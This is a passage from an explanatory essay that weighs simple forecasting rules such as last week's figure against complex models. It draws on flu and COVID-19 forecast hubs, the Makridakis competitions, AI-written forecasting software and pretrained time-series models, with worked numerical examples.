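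Her argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Take a series with a long-run average of 10 that closes half the gap to that average every week, plus random noise with a variance of 1:

*y*(*t*) = 10 + 0.5 × (*y*(*t* − 1) − 10) + noise

After a week at 14, for example, the best forecast for the next week is 12. A forecaster knows this formula exactly. Then the long-run average jumps from 10 to 12, and she doesn't notice. If the series starts at 10, this is what happens on average:

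| Week after the jump | Series | Old model's forecast | Old model's miss | Recency forecast | Recency miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11.75 | 10.75 | 1 | 11.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 11.875 | 10.875 | 1 | 11.75 | 0.125 |

Both miss by the same amount in the first week. After that, the heuristic's miss halves every week, while the old model goes on missing by 1 because its formula still pulls every forecast toward 10. (In Castle's own version the heuristic's bias disappears after a single week. That is correct for a series without memory, like the café's daily sales.)

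In calm times, though, the heuristic is less accurate than the correct model, because it carries last week's noise into this week's forecast. The variance of the series is 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.33. The heuristic's mean squared error is the variance of the change from one week to the next, which is 2 × 1.33 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.33, compared with 1.0 for the correct model. Once the average has jumped and the series has settled, the heuristic's error is again 1.33, but the old model's is 1 + 1² = 2. If the model's average is out of date for a fraction *f* of the time, its mean squared error is 1 + *f*. Ignoring the few weeks of transition after each jump, the heuristic is more accurate overall only if *f* is more than a third.

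The size of the jump also matters. If the average had moved by 1 instead of 2, the old model would have missed by 0.5 every week, for a mean squared error of 1.25, and would have beaten the heuristic even if nobody ever corrected it. With a jump of 4, the heuristic has the lower error as soon as the model is out of date for more than a twelfth of the time. So instability favors the heuristic only when the shifts are large compared with the noise and the people in charge of the model are slow to notice them.

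GFT seems to have met both conditions. Its formula contained no long-run average for flu, but it did assume a fixed relationship between searches and doctor visits. When people began to search more for the same amount of illness, the estimates were too high in almost every week until Google refitted the model. Random errors would have fallen on both sides of the truth, but GFT's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

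Castle also disputes that large models must overfit. A researcher who starts with 10,000 irrelevant variables and keeps only those that pass a significance test at the 0.0001 level will retain about one of them on average. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, object that she offers no evidence that this works in practice, and point out that cutting 50 million search terms to 45 did not stop GFT from failing. That is true, but it hardly answers Castle, who says herself that a good model can fail because the world changes after the model is fitted. Strict selection protects against accidental matches, such as searches for high school basketball, but not against a genuine relationship that later changes.

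The reply concedes a good deal on the main question. It says that the relationship between adaptability and simplicity needs systematic study, and that researchers should ask which model suits which situation rather than whether simple or complex models are more accurate. This is Gigerenzer's usual position on ecological rationality, and it is easier to defend than the claim that complexity itself made GFT fail.

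### Growth and lead time

Last week's figure is a poor guide when an epidemic is growing fast. If cases double every week, the heuristic always predicts half the true number, and Castle says it "cannot hope to forecast" during exponential growth. It also does not account for the time of year. She cites Doornik's finding that an unusually high level of flu at Thanksgiving, when it is normally low, makes a bad winter much more likely.

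The reply tries to deal with growth by adding a trend:

*p*(*t*) = *o*(*t* − 1) + *a* × (*o*(*t* − 1) − *o*(*t* − 2))

Setting *a* to 0 gives the recency heuristic. Setting it to 1 gives the trend-recency heuristic, which predicts that the latest change will repeat itself. Fitting *a* to the three years of data up to March 2007, just before the test period, gave 0.44. If the last three figures were 1, 2 and 4 and the next is 8, the forecasts are 4 for plain recency, 4.88 for the fitted version and 6 for trend-recency. On the actual flu data, however, including the trend reduced the mean absolute error only slightly, and plain recency had a lower percentage error than trend-recency. Flu in the United States presumably doesn't keep up that kind of growth for long enough for the trend to help much.

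Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, complain that the original paper tested a single series. That is a little harsh, given the ten regions, but all ten were in one country and the test covered only one disease. They also note that the heuristic gives a single number with no measure of uncertainty. Their most interesting suggestion is to train one complex model on many places. Because an epidemic reaches different regions at different times, the model could learn from the earliest ones what tends to happen next. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call this an excellent direction for further tests, and forecasting competitions have since provided some of these tests.

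A final objection, which Moss raises in *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”*, is that one week's lead time is too short for health services to prepare, though Moss regards the heuristic as a useful baseline. The CDC's schedule makes the lead time even shorter. The agency publishes each week's figure on the Friday of the following week, and its reporting week ends on Saturday, so the heuristic can predict a week's figure only when one day of that week is left.

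## Influenza and COVID-19 forecasts judged against the last observed value

Hospitals need forecasts beyond the current week to plan beds and staff, and the CDC has asked research teams for them since the 2013–14 flu season. It collects them through forecast hubs, shared platforms where teams predict the same quantities in the same format before anyone knows the outcome. The flu hub is called FluSight. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020 as a partnership between the CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports over 92 million predictions of cases, hospitalizations and deaths from 110 models by May 2022. Teams could use any data and code.

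A forecasting hub is a fairer test than the one Google Flu Trends failed, because every team can use the latest official figures and nobody can adjust a forecast afterwards. FluSight teams used to forecast the share of doctor visits that were flu-related, but since 2021–22 the evaluations have covered hospital admissions. In 2023–24, teams forecast admissions in every state for the current week and up to three weeks ahead.

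The CDC adds an ensemble forecast, which is the median of the teams' forecasts, and a baseline forecast centered on last week's figure, with a range that reflects the noise in the data. The baseline is the recency heuristic plus a measure of uncertainty, which Ben Taieb and Taylor complained the heuristic lacks.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

Teams submit a median and a set of prediction intervals, such as one that should contain the outcome 50% of the time and a wider one that should contain it 95% of the time. The hubs grade these forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better. It penalizes wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

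Suppose two teams both give a median of 100 admissions, but one is more confident than the other:

| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 100 people are admitted | WIS if 120 are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 98–102 | 95–105 | 0.5 | 17.7 |
| Cautious | 90–110 | 70–140 | 2.7 | 10.7 |

Suppose 120 people are admitted. The cautious team's median contributes half its miss of 20, or 10. Its 50% interval contributes a quarter of its width plus the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, 5 + 10 = 15. Its 95% interval contains the outcome, so it adds one-fortieth of its width, 1.75. The total is 26.75, and dividing by 2.5, the number of intervals plus a half, gives a score of 10.7. If a team claimed complete certainty by shrinking every interval to a single number, its score would be the size of its miss.

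Relative WIS is a model's score divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model beat the recency heuristic. FluSight calculates it on the logarithms of the counts to stop large states from dominating the result.

### One week ahead and four weeks ahead

The heuristic's accuracy depends heavily on how far ahead it predicts. Gigerenzer cites a 2021 paper by Aiken and co-authors, who tested two linear regressions, a random forest and a neural network on flu data. According to him, none predicted better than recency one to two weeks ahead, but at three to four weeks recency became less effective and the neural network was best. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards the Use of Neural Networks for Influenza Prediction* (2019), also found that the network outperformed other data-driven methods only beyond two weeks. Adding Google search data improved the other machine-learning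 methods but not the network.

A longer horizon increases both the advantage of understanding the trend and the error from misjudging it. If admissions stand at 100 and grow by 20% a week, they will reach 120 next week and 207 in four weeks. The heuristic predicts 100 for both dates, which is 17% too low at one week and 52% too low at four. A model that projects the growth forward gets both right. But if admissions level off at 100 instead, the heuristic is exactly right and the model's four-week forecast is more than twice the true figure.

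### Flu after the pandemic

COVID-19 disrupted the usual pattern of flu so badly that the CDC held no flu challenge in 2020–21, for lack of flu. Gigerenzer cites a test on flu-like illness from February 2021 to May 2022, when the disruption was still going on. The researchers used six kinds of model, fitting each one both to data going back to 2010 and to data from January 2020 onward. They also averaged each set of six, which makes fourteen models in all. The best was exponential smoothing, which in its basic form is

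new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest value − old forecast)

Setting α to 1 gives the recency heuristic. With α at 0.5, the latest figure gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and each earlier figure half as much as the one after it. The winner was therefore similar to recency, but it gives some weight to earlier figures and fits α to the data. Gigerenzer reports that none of the others could consistently beat recency. A small neural network fitted to the shorter history ranked in the top tenth for nearly a quarter of its forecasts but did very badly on many others, as one would expect from a flexible method with so few weeks of data.

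FluSight's live results from that period were similar. Only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and twelve models did the following season, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024). In 2023–24, when the timing and intensity of flu were back within their pre-pandemic range, the baseline beat only nine of 28 models, according to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

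This is roughly what the stable-world principle predicts. Last week's figure was hard to beat while flu patterns were unusual and became easier to beat as they returned to normal. The evidence is weak because it covers three seasons with different entrants. Hospital admissions were also a new target in 2021–22, so teams had little history to learn from and might have improved with more data even if flu had been equally unusual every year.

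A longer comparison, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning in the six seasons before the pandemic, but not consistently in the four seasons from 2021–22 onward. If instability hurts complex methods, machine learning should have fallen further behind after the pandemic. The change of target complicates this comparison too, and machine learning may have improved. Teams with more years in the challenge also tended to be more accurate, perhaps because experience helps or because weak teams drop out. Some entrants in the hubs relied on human judgment, but the analysis compared types of model, so it provides little evidence on whether people forecast better than algorithms.

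### Why the average of many models was steadier

The CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts in every one of those ten seasons, and no single type of model matched that. In 2023–24 it beat the baseline in every jurisdiction and did better than all but one of the 28 models, a University of Massachusetts model that combines several sources of flu data. A different model led in 2024–25. That season's best average score was 128.6 and the ensemble's was 140.8, according to *season summary 2025* by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. Rankings also shifted among forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), each model was the most accurate for some places and weeks, while the ensemble's performance varied less. A forecaster who could identify the next season's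 best model in advance would do better than the ensemble, but the best model keeps changing.

The advantage of averaging follows from a simple identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members around their average

Suppose three models forecast 80, 110 and 140 admissions, and the outcome is 100. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their spread around the average forecast of 110 is (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600. The squared error of the average forecast is 100, which equals 700 − 600, as the identity requires. The errors partly cancel because one model was too low and the others too high. FluSight takes the median instead of the mean, which also limits the effect of a single extreme forecast. If the third model had forecast 1,400, the median would still be 110.

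The ensemble is hard to classify as simple or complex. Many of its models are complicated, but the rule that combines them treats them all alike, with no fitted weights, much like the equal-weight rules that Gigerenzer recommends for uncertain situations. This suggests that a simple rule can be most useful when applied to the output of complex methods.

Averaging forecasts reduces error only slightly when the models share a mistake. Suppose the three models all extend a rise that has just ended, forecasting 130, 140 and 150 when the observed value is 100. Their average squared error is 1,667, and the squared error of their average forecast is still 1,600. Models seem to share mistakes in a similar way when an epidemic turns. In 2023–24 the ensemble's 50% interval for the whole country missed both the rise in November and the decline in January, and the teams' 95% intervals missed the observed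 value most often at the peak.

The problem returned in 2025–26, when the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) warned that forecasts had become less accurate while admissions were rising. In the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), the ensemble forecast between 4,100 and 24,000 admissions for the last week of February, a range too wide to be of much use to a hospital manager.

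Outside information might improve these forecasts. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes a deep-learning model that used the share of infections due to each virus variant, along with mobility, survey and climate data. A fast-spreading new variant can signal a surge before total cases rise. The developers report that their model consistently beat the CDC's ensemble over a year, especially in forecasts three and four weeks ahead.

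### Forecasting programs written by an AI

Claims to have beaten the ensemble depend on which data the challenger used. The most prominent claim comes from Google's *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), which describes a system that writes scientific software. A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. The language model uses its broad training to write the code, which then makes the forecasts.

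For COVID-19 hospitalizations in 2024–25, Google's model had an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble, where lower is better. But Google ran the comparison after the season had ended, and Bracher and Funk (2026) argue in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that this timing explains virtually the whole gain. Hospitals often report late, so a state's first figure for a week might be 60 admissions and its final figure 90. In that case, the hub's teams would have had to forecast from 60, while Google's model would have started from 90. The same issue came up in the test of Google Flu Trends against last week's figure.

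Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much officials later revised the last figure available at the time:

| Later revision of the last figure | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where revisions hardly changed the figure, Google's model and the ensemble performed equally well. Google's model still had a modest lead in the middle rows, which may reflect smaller leaks or a little real skill. When Bracher and Funk sorted revisions by the number of admissions instead of the percentage, the lead was only 2% across all cases with revisions of ten admissions or fewer. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for a fifth of the total gain. Bracher and Funk still consider it impressive that an automatically written program matched the ensemble.

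*EpiGuard* (2026) gives a larger role to a language model, which assesses the evidence and chooses from a pool of forecasting models. In a case study of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the system used twelve weeks of case counts to forecast the next four and detected the rise before the official alert. This is encouraging, but one outbreak is not enough to estimate how often the system would raise a false alarm. The result would also be less impressive if the twelve weeks of counts included cases that doctors reported late.

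Martinson and colleagues later submitted real-time forecasts from a revised version of Google's system to the hubs during the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk report that it ranked first for all three diseases it covered. The revised version combines several programs instead of picking one, so here too averaging may explain part of its success. One season is also a short record, given how often the leader changes.

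Even so, this is strong evidence against the broad form of the principle. Epidemics are one of Gigerenzer's main examples of an unstable world, and a complex method came first with no access to later data. Its success does not show that anyone can now forecast when cases will start rising or falling, because a season's average includes many ordinary weeks, and the CDC was issuing its warnings about flu forecasts that same winter. "Epidemic" seems too broad a category for deciding between simple and complex methods. How well last week's figure predicts later ones depends on what is being forecast, how far ahead, and whether the outbreak is growing, peaking or fading. A hospital may do fine using last week's admissions to order masks for next week, but a model would help more in deciding whether to postpone operations a month from now. The hospital should still leave some beds free in case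 admissions rise unexpectedly.

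## The Makridakis forecasting competitions

The M competitions, which the Greek forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run since 1982, cover thousands of time series, mainly from business and economics. Entrants forecast values that the organizers have held back or that do not exist yet, and the organizers compare the results with simple benchmarks. For two decades the competitions were some of the best evidence that simple methods could match complex ones. Since 2018 the results have mostly favored complex methods.

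The Makridakis competitions grew out of a dispute over a 1979 study. Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested standard forecasting methods on 111 series and found that simple ones did at least as well as Box–Jenkins models, which predict a series from its past values and past errors. Many statisticians considered these models the state of the art. When Makridakis and Hibon presented the study to the Royal Statistical Society, several discussants blamed the result on how the models had been fitted. Makridakis responded by inviting experts to apply their own methods.

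| Competition | Series | Entrants | Most accurate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, 1982 | 1,001 | 6 | Exponential smoothing | The winner was itself a simple method |
| M2, 1987–89 | 29, forecast live | 5 | Averages of several forecasts | Human judgment did not improve on statistical forecasts |
| M3, 2000 | 3,003 | 15 | Theta, a simple method | 2.5 percentage points over the seasonally adjusted naive forecast |
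| M4, 2018 | 100,000 | 49 | Hybrid of smoothing and a neural network | 9.4% over an average of three simple methods |
| M5, 2020 | 42,840, Walmart sales | 5,507 teams | Gradient-boosted trees | 22.4% over exponential smoothing |
| M6, 2022–23 | 100 stocks and funds, forecast live | 226 teams | No single type of method | About 2% over equal odds |

### The simple methods and the scaled error

The simplest benchmark is the naive forecast, or recency heuristic. Its seasonal version repeats the latest value from the same point in the cycle, so a café owner using it would expect this Saturday's sales to match last Saturday's.

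Exponential smoothing, which did best in the test on flu-like illness in 2021–22, moves the old forecast a fraction α of the way toward each new value. Suppose the café owner starts with a forecast of 52 lunches, sets α to 0.25, and then sells 60, 50 and 58:

1. 52 + 0.25 × (60 − 52) = 54
2. 54 + 0.25 × (50 − 54) = 53
3. 53 + 0.25 × (58 − 53) = 54.25

Her forecast for every later day is now 54.25. More elaborate versions also track a trend and a seasonal pattern, updating each in the same way. Theta, the M3 winner, is roughly exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a straight trend line.

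M4's main benchmark averaged three versions of smoothing: one with no trend, one that extends the trend indefinitely and one that lets it fade.

To compare errors across series of different sizes, forecasters often use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a method's average miss by the average miss of one-step-ahead naive forecasts on the past data. If past daily sales were 50, 54, 52 and 58, the naive forecasts would have missed by 4, 2 and 6, an average of 4. If a method then forecasts 56 and 57, and sales are 59 and 54, it misses by 3 each time, so its MASE is 3/4 = 0.75. A value below 1 doesn't prove that the method beat the naive forecast on the new days, because the naive misses come from past data and from forecasting one day ahead, which is usually easier than forecasting several.

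M5 squared the errors before averaging them, then took the square root of the ratio, which gives 0.69 in this example. It used squared errors because many products sell nothing on most days. If a product sells 0, 0, 0 and 5 units, always forecasting zero gives the smallest average absolute error, but a shop that followed that forecast would never stock the product. The average squared error is smallest when the forecast is 1.25, the average number of units sold.

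### Simple methods ahead, 1982 to 2000

M1 confirmed the 1979 result. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the most accurate method was a simple form of exponential smoothing rather than a Box–Jenkins model, and that averaging several forecasts improved accuracy further. M3 tripled the number of series and included neural networks, but Theta came first, with an average percentage error one percentage point lower than that of Box–Jenkins. Such results supported the broader view that complexity harms accuracy, which Green and Armstrong later defended in a review.

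M2 tested the other half of Gigerenzer's principle, the claim about human judgment. Forecasters worked in real time and could adjust their statistical forecasts using inside information from companies and their own knowledge of the economy. The adjustments did not help. However, the organizers had disguised the company data by multiplying it by undisclosed numbers, and in *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) doubt that this was a fair test of judgment. M1, M3 and M4 were even less fair as tests of judgment, since entrants did not know what most of the series measured.

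### M4 and the hybrid

M4 seemed at first to continue the pattern. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than the average of three simple methods, and that only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

But the winner also used a neural network. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, combined it with exponential smoothing, as Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition* describes. The smoothing formulas tracked the level and seasonal pattern of each series, so the network did not have to learn from a few dozen noisy values that, for example, sales rise every December. The network learned from many series at once how to forecast what remained. The runner-up used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of several standard forecasts.

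The hybrid beat the benchmark by 9.4%, a large margin for these competitions, but a median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as the two leading entries, according to Makridakis and colleagues' account of M5. M4 therefore showed that a complex method could win, but not that complexity was needed to do nearly as well.

In the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, Makridakis concluded that single statistical or machine-learning methods were "of limited value" and recommended hybrids and combinations instead.

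### Walmart's sales

M5 used data from a single company, Walmart, which provided daily sales of 3,049 products in ten American stores from January 2011 to June 2016. There were 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and combining them by department, store, state and other groupings brought the number of series to 42,840. Teams forecast the last 28 days. Besides past sales, they had prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state's stores accepted federal food benefits.

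YeonJun Im, a South Korean undergraduate with little forecasting experience, won with LightGBM, a program for building gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether it is Saturday and whether the price has fallen, and gives a forecast for each group. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) explains that LightGBM builds trees in sequence, each reducing the errors left by the one before. If the first tree forecasts seven sales on a Saturday but discounted products sell nine, the next tree can add some of the missing two when there is a discount.

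Im trained separate models for each store, each product category within a store and each department within a store, rather than one model for all the series. This gave 110 groups, and he trained two models for each. One of the two used its own forecasts for earlier days to forecast later days. Each product's final forecast was a plain average of the forecasts from six of the 220 models. Even the smallest groups contained hundreds of series on average, so every model learned from many products.

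His error was 22.4% lower than that of the best of the organizers' 24 benchmarks, which chose a version of exponential smoothing for each product in each store and added up the forecasts. The top 50 teams all beat that benchmark by more than 14%. Makridakis and colleagues write that all 50 used machine learning, although only 17 of them described their methods.

Most entrants did much worse. Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the naive forecast, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast and only 7.5% beat the best benchmark, which used exponential smoothing. If every team had selected its most accurate submission, 12.2% would have beaten that benchmark.

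The winner's advantage also depended on what he was forecasting. Calculated from the organizers' published scores, his error was about 53% lower than the benchmark's for Walmart's total sales, but only about 3% lower for single products in single stores. Random ups and downs largely cancel out in the total, leaving trends, weekly patterns and holiday effects that a good model can learn, while daily sales of one product in one store are mostly noise.

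### Why one model can afford more parameters

Ben Taieb and Taylor distinguish local forecasting, which fits a separate model to every series, from global forecasting, which fits one model to them all. They point out that a global model can be more complex with less danger of overfitting. Linear regression shows why. Fitting *k* parameters to *n* independent observations adds roughly

noise variance × *k*/*n*

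to the expected squared error. This is the variance term in the formula that Gigerenzer and Brighton use to defend heuristics.

If a chain has 1,000 cafés with 100 days of sales each and a noise variance of 36, a separate five-parameter model for each café adds 36 × 5/100 = 1.8 to the error. A shared model with 500 parameters is fitted to all 100,000 observations, so it adds 36 × 500/100,000 = 0.18. The shared model has a hundred times as many parameters as each café's model but a tenth of the variance. It still has fewer parameters than the 5,000 in the separate models combined.

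The saving is smaller if the cafés' sales move together. A thousand cafés that all close for the same snowstorm provide little more information about snowstorms than one café does. Sharing can also introduce bias if the cafés differ in ways that the model's inputs don't reveal. Im's models received past sales and labels for the product and store, which let them treat products differently while sharing what they had learned about holidays. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe this type of learning as moving part of the problem of too many parameters from the individual task to the pooled data, and say that no full theory explains when it works. (Pretrained forecasting models take the idea further by learning from series in many unrelated fields.)

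Pooling data across products might matter more than using boosted trees. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) returned to M5's second contest, in which teams forecast a range of possible sales, and found that a lasso regression trained across products would have made the top 50. Lasso is a linear method, much simpler than boosted trees.

A statistical model also did well while that contest was running. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes an entry, from the same family as exponential smoothing, that placed sixth out of 909. The entry had the best result for single products in single stores, the forecasts that matter most for restocking shelves.

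In the early competitions, forecasters usually fit each series separately, so a complex method had to learn everything from one short history. Such scarce data makes it hard for complex methods to do well, whether or not the world is changing. The stable-world principle does say that complex algorithms need plenty of data, but M4 and M5 suggest that this should include data from related problems.

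### Twelve months in the markets

M6 moved to financial markets, one of Gigerenzer's standard examples of an unstable world. Every four weeks from March 2022, teams forecast the relative returns of 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) over the next four weeks. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would rank in the bottom fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio.

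The forecasting benchmark gave each asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth. On M6's scale, where zero is perfect, this scores 0.16. A team that gave every asset a 100% chance of finishing in the top fifth would score 0.40, so overconfident teams could score far worse than the benchmark. The investment benchmark put equal amounts into all 100 assets. Organizers judged portfolios by their return divided by its volatility.

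Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 23.3% beat the forecasting benchmark, 28.8% beat the investment benchmark and 6.7% beat both. None of the teams that beat both improved on the benchmark's forecasts by more than 2.2%. Across teams, forecasting and investment scores were almost uncorrelated. A few portfolios returned around 30%, but Makridakis and colleagues found little evidence that superior insight explained the best investment results, and one year is too short to rule out luck.

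This fits the principle's claim that complex algorithms lose their advantage. Giving equal odds to every outcome for every asset produced a forecasting error of 0.16, nearly as good as the best entry. But the M6 results don't favor human judgment either. The 14 entries that relied purely on judgment had worse investment results on average than the data-driven ones. The organizers conclude that judgment also forecast worse, but their figures are mixed. The judgment entries had a slightly lower average error, at 0.175 against 0.182, but a worse average rank. With only 14 such entries, neither difference is strong evidence, and both average errors are worse than the equal-odds score.

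Some of the top forecasters used traditional statistics and others used machine learning, and the organizers found no clear link between a method's sophistication and its success. The average of the teams' forecasts always beat the benchmark. M6 is apparently still the latest competition in the series.

### Measuring methods or entrants

The winning margins in M5 and M6 suggest that supermarket sales are easier to predict than stock returns, even though a smaller share of teams beat the best benchmark in M5 than beat the forecasting benchmark in M6. Those shares are hard to compare because the benchmarks differed in difficulty and the entrants differed too. M5 ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests that anyone can join, and most teams made only one submission. In M6, 39 of the 163 teams submitted once at the beginning and never updated their forecasts, whereas all five forecasting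 prizewinners updated theirs every time. The share of teams that beat a benchmark measures how a typical entrant performs, so the winning margin is better evidence of what a method can achieve, although with thousands of teams it also reflects luck.

M5's scoring left considerable room for luck, because a team could gain a lot by happening to get the overall trend right during the single 28-day test period. The twelve levels of aggregation counted equally, so the one series for total sales carried as much weight as all 30,490 product-store series together. The five broadest levels contained only 24 series but made up five-twelfths of the score. The runner-up adjusted his product forecasts to match a neural network's forecasts of the trend at those five levels.

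A later comparison suggests that the choice of test period matters. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) tested LightGBM against a newer method, which it calls a world model. On M5's original 28 days, LightGBM's error was 0.551 and the newer model's was 0.643. Over the last 84 days of the data, LightGBM was more accurate only for stores and larger groups, while the newer model was more accurate for individual items. Averaging the two models' forecasts gave more accurate results than either model alone at both levels.

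Many of M5's leading teams, working separately, chose boosted trees and beat the benchmark by a wide margin. That is very unlikely to be luck, though which of them came first may well have been.

Critics also ask whether the series resemble those that forecasters meet at work. In *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), practitioners at Google praised M4 but saw differences from the forecasting tasks they face. M5 was closer to a real retail problem, but it covered only one retailer. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) sensibly suggests that forecasters find the part of the competition's data most like their own and see which methods did best there.

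In their report on M5, the organizers concede that machine learning has overturned their earlier finding, which favored simple methods, but they limit the claim to retail sales and ask for tests on other kinds of data.

### Was M5 a stable world?

Gigerenzer could accept the M5 result and argue, with good reason, that Walmart's sales are stable. The stores were the same throughout, the forecasts covered only four weeks, and the teams had over five years of history. The organizers deliberately chose a test period with special events, but these were Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA finals, which all happen every year.

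This reply risks making the principle true by definition if shopping counts as stable because it turned out to be predictable. The test used a later period than the training data, as Gigerenzer requires of "real prediction". It also involved human behavior, and he has said that algorithms are "not good" whenever human behavior is involved. The reply is harder to apply to M4, because its series came from six fields, including economics and finance, and a partly neural method still won.

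None of the first five competitions deliberately tested how forecasting methods perform after a sudden break. M5 opened on March 3, 2020, and ran while shoppers were emptying store shelves because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but its teams were forecasting Walmart's sales for June 2016.

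## Pretrained forecasting models applied to new time series

The winner of M5 had to train 220 models on Walmart's own sales. Developers train a time-series foundation model only once, on a large collection of series from many fields. A user can then give it the history of a new series and get a forecast almost immediately, with no further training. Forecasters call this zero-shot forecasting. It is a good test of the stable-world principle because simple rules ought to win when a complex model has very little data on the series it is forecasting, as may happen here.

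### From a history to a forecast

Google's TimesFM-2.5, which has 200 million parameters, and Amazon's Chronos-2 follow roughly the same steps, most of which Chen and Wang describe in their review:

1. Scale. The program subtracts the history's average and divides by its standard deviation. A café that sells 40, 60, 40 and 60 lunches becomes −1, 1, −1, 1, and so does a power station that produces 4,000, 6,000, 4,000 and 6,000 megawatts. What the model learned from one can then apply to the other.
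2. Cut. It divides the scaled series into patches, runs of consecutive values that the network treats as single units, or tokens. With 32 values to a patch, 1,024 hours become 32 tokens, and comparing every token with every other takes about a thousandth of the work.
3. Weigh. The network is a transformer, the design behind language models. It combines the patches using weights that it recalculates for each new history, so the same hour last week can count for more than this morning.
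4. Forecast. For each future step it returns several quantiles, such as a median and a value that the outcome should exceed only one time in ten.
5. Restore. The program reverses the scaling, so −1 becomes 40 lunches again.

The first version of Chronos sorted each scaled value into one of a fixed set of bins and treated the bins like words, which limited how precise a forecast could be.

In pretraining, the network forecasts the hidden end of one series after another, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty. For the quantile that outcomes should exceed one time in ten, the penalty is 0.9 times the miss if the outcome is higher and 0.1 times the miss if it is lower. If the model gives 70 lunches for this quantile, the penalty is 9 if the café sells 80 and 1 if it sells 60. Over many series, the total penalty is smallest when one outcome in ten lies above the quantile.

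The training data are part real and part synthetic. *TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) introduces a smaller model trained on about two million series from 40 datasets, 31 of them real. Some synthetic series contain deliberate changes of regime, so a model may have been trained on thousands of artificial breaks before it forecasts a real one.

"Zero-shot" is a narrower claim for time series models than for language models. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) points out that these models extend to new series but not to new kinds of problem. The term also doesn't specify what information a system used. In *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that it covers systems that look up similar series in an external store while forecasting, and they want benchmarks to list those systems separately.

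### Scores on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

GIFT-Eval is a benchmark of 97 tasks from 23 datasets, with readings taken anywhere from every ten seconds to once a year. On each task it divides a method's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, and the final score is the geometric mean of these ratios. A score below 1 beats the seasonal naive forecast. Point error is the scaled error of a single best guess. Probability error grades the whole range of outcomes, much as the weighted interval score does for flu. Honda (2026), in *Don't Learn the Shape*, gives both:

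| Method | How it learns | Point error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained, zero-shot | 0.698 | 0.485 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained, zero-shot | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained, zero-shot | 0.728 | 0.516 |
| PatchTST | Neural network trained on each dataset | 0.849 | 0.587 |
| Seasonal naive | Repeats the last cycle | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exponential smoothing | Fitted to each series | 1.067 | 0.833 |
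| AutoARIMA | Fitted to each series | 1.074 | 0.912 |
| Theta | Fitted to each series | 1.090 | 1.244 |

AutoARIMA picks a Box–Jenkins model automatically. It and exponential smoothing have higher point error than the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle, but lower probability error. This is probably because the seasonal naive forecast's ranges are poor even when its central guess is decent. Reporting only one measure can therefore make the classical methods look better or worse than this simple rule. Chronos-2 does best on both measures, with point error 35% lower than AutoARIMA's and probability error 47% lower.

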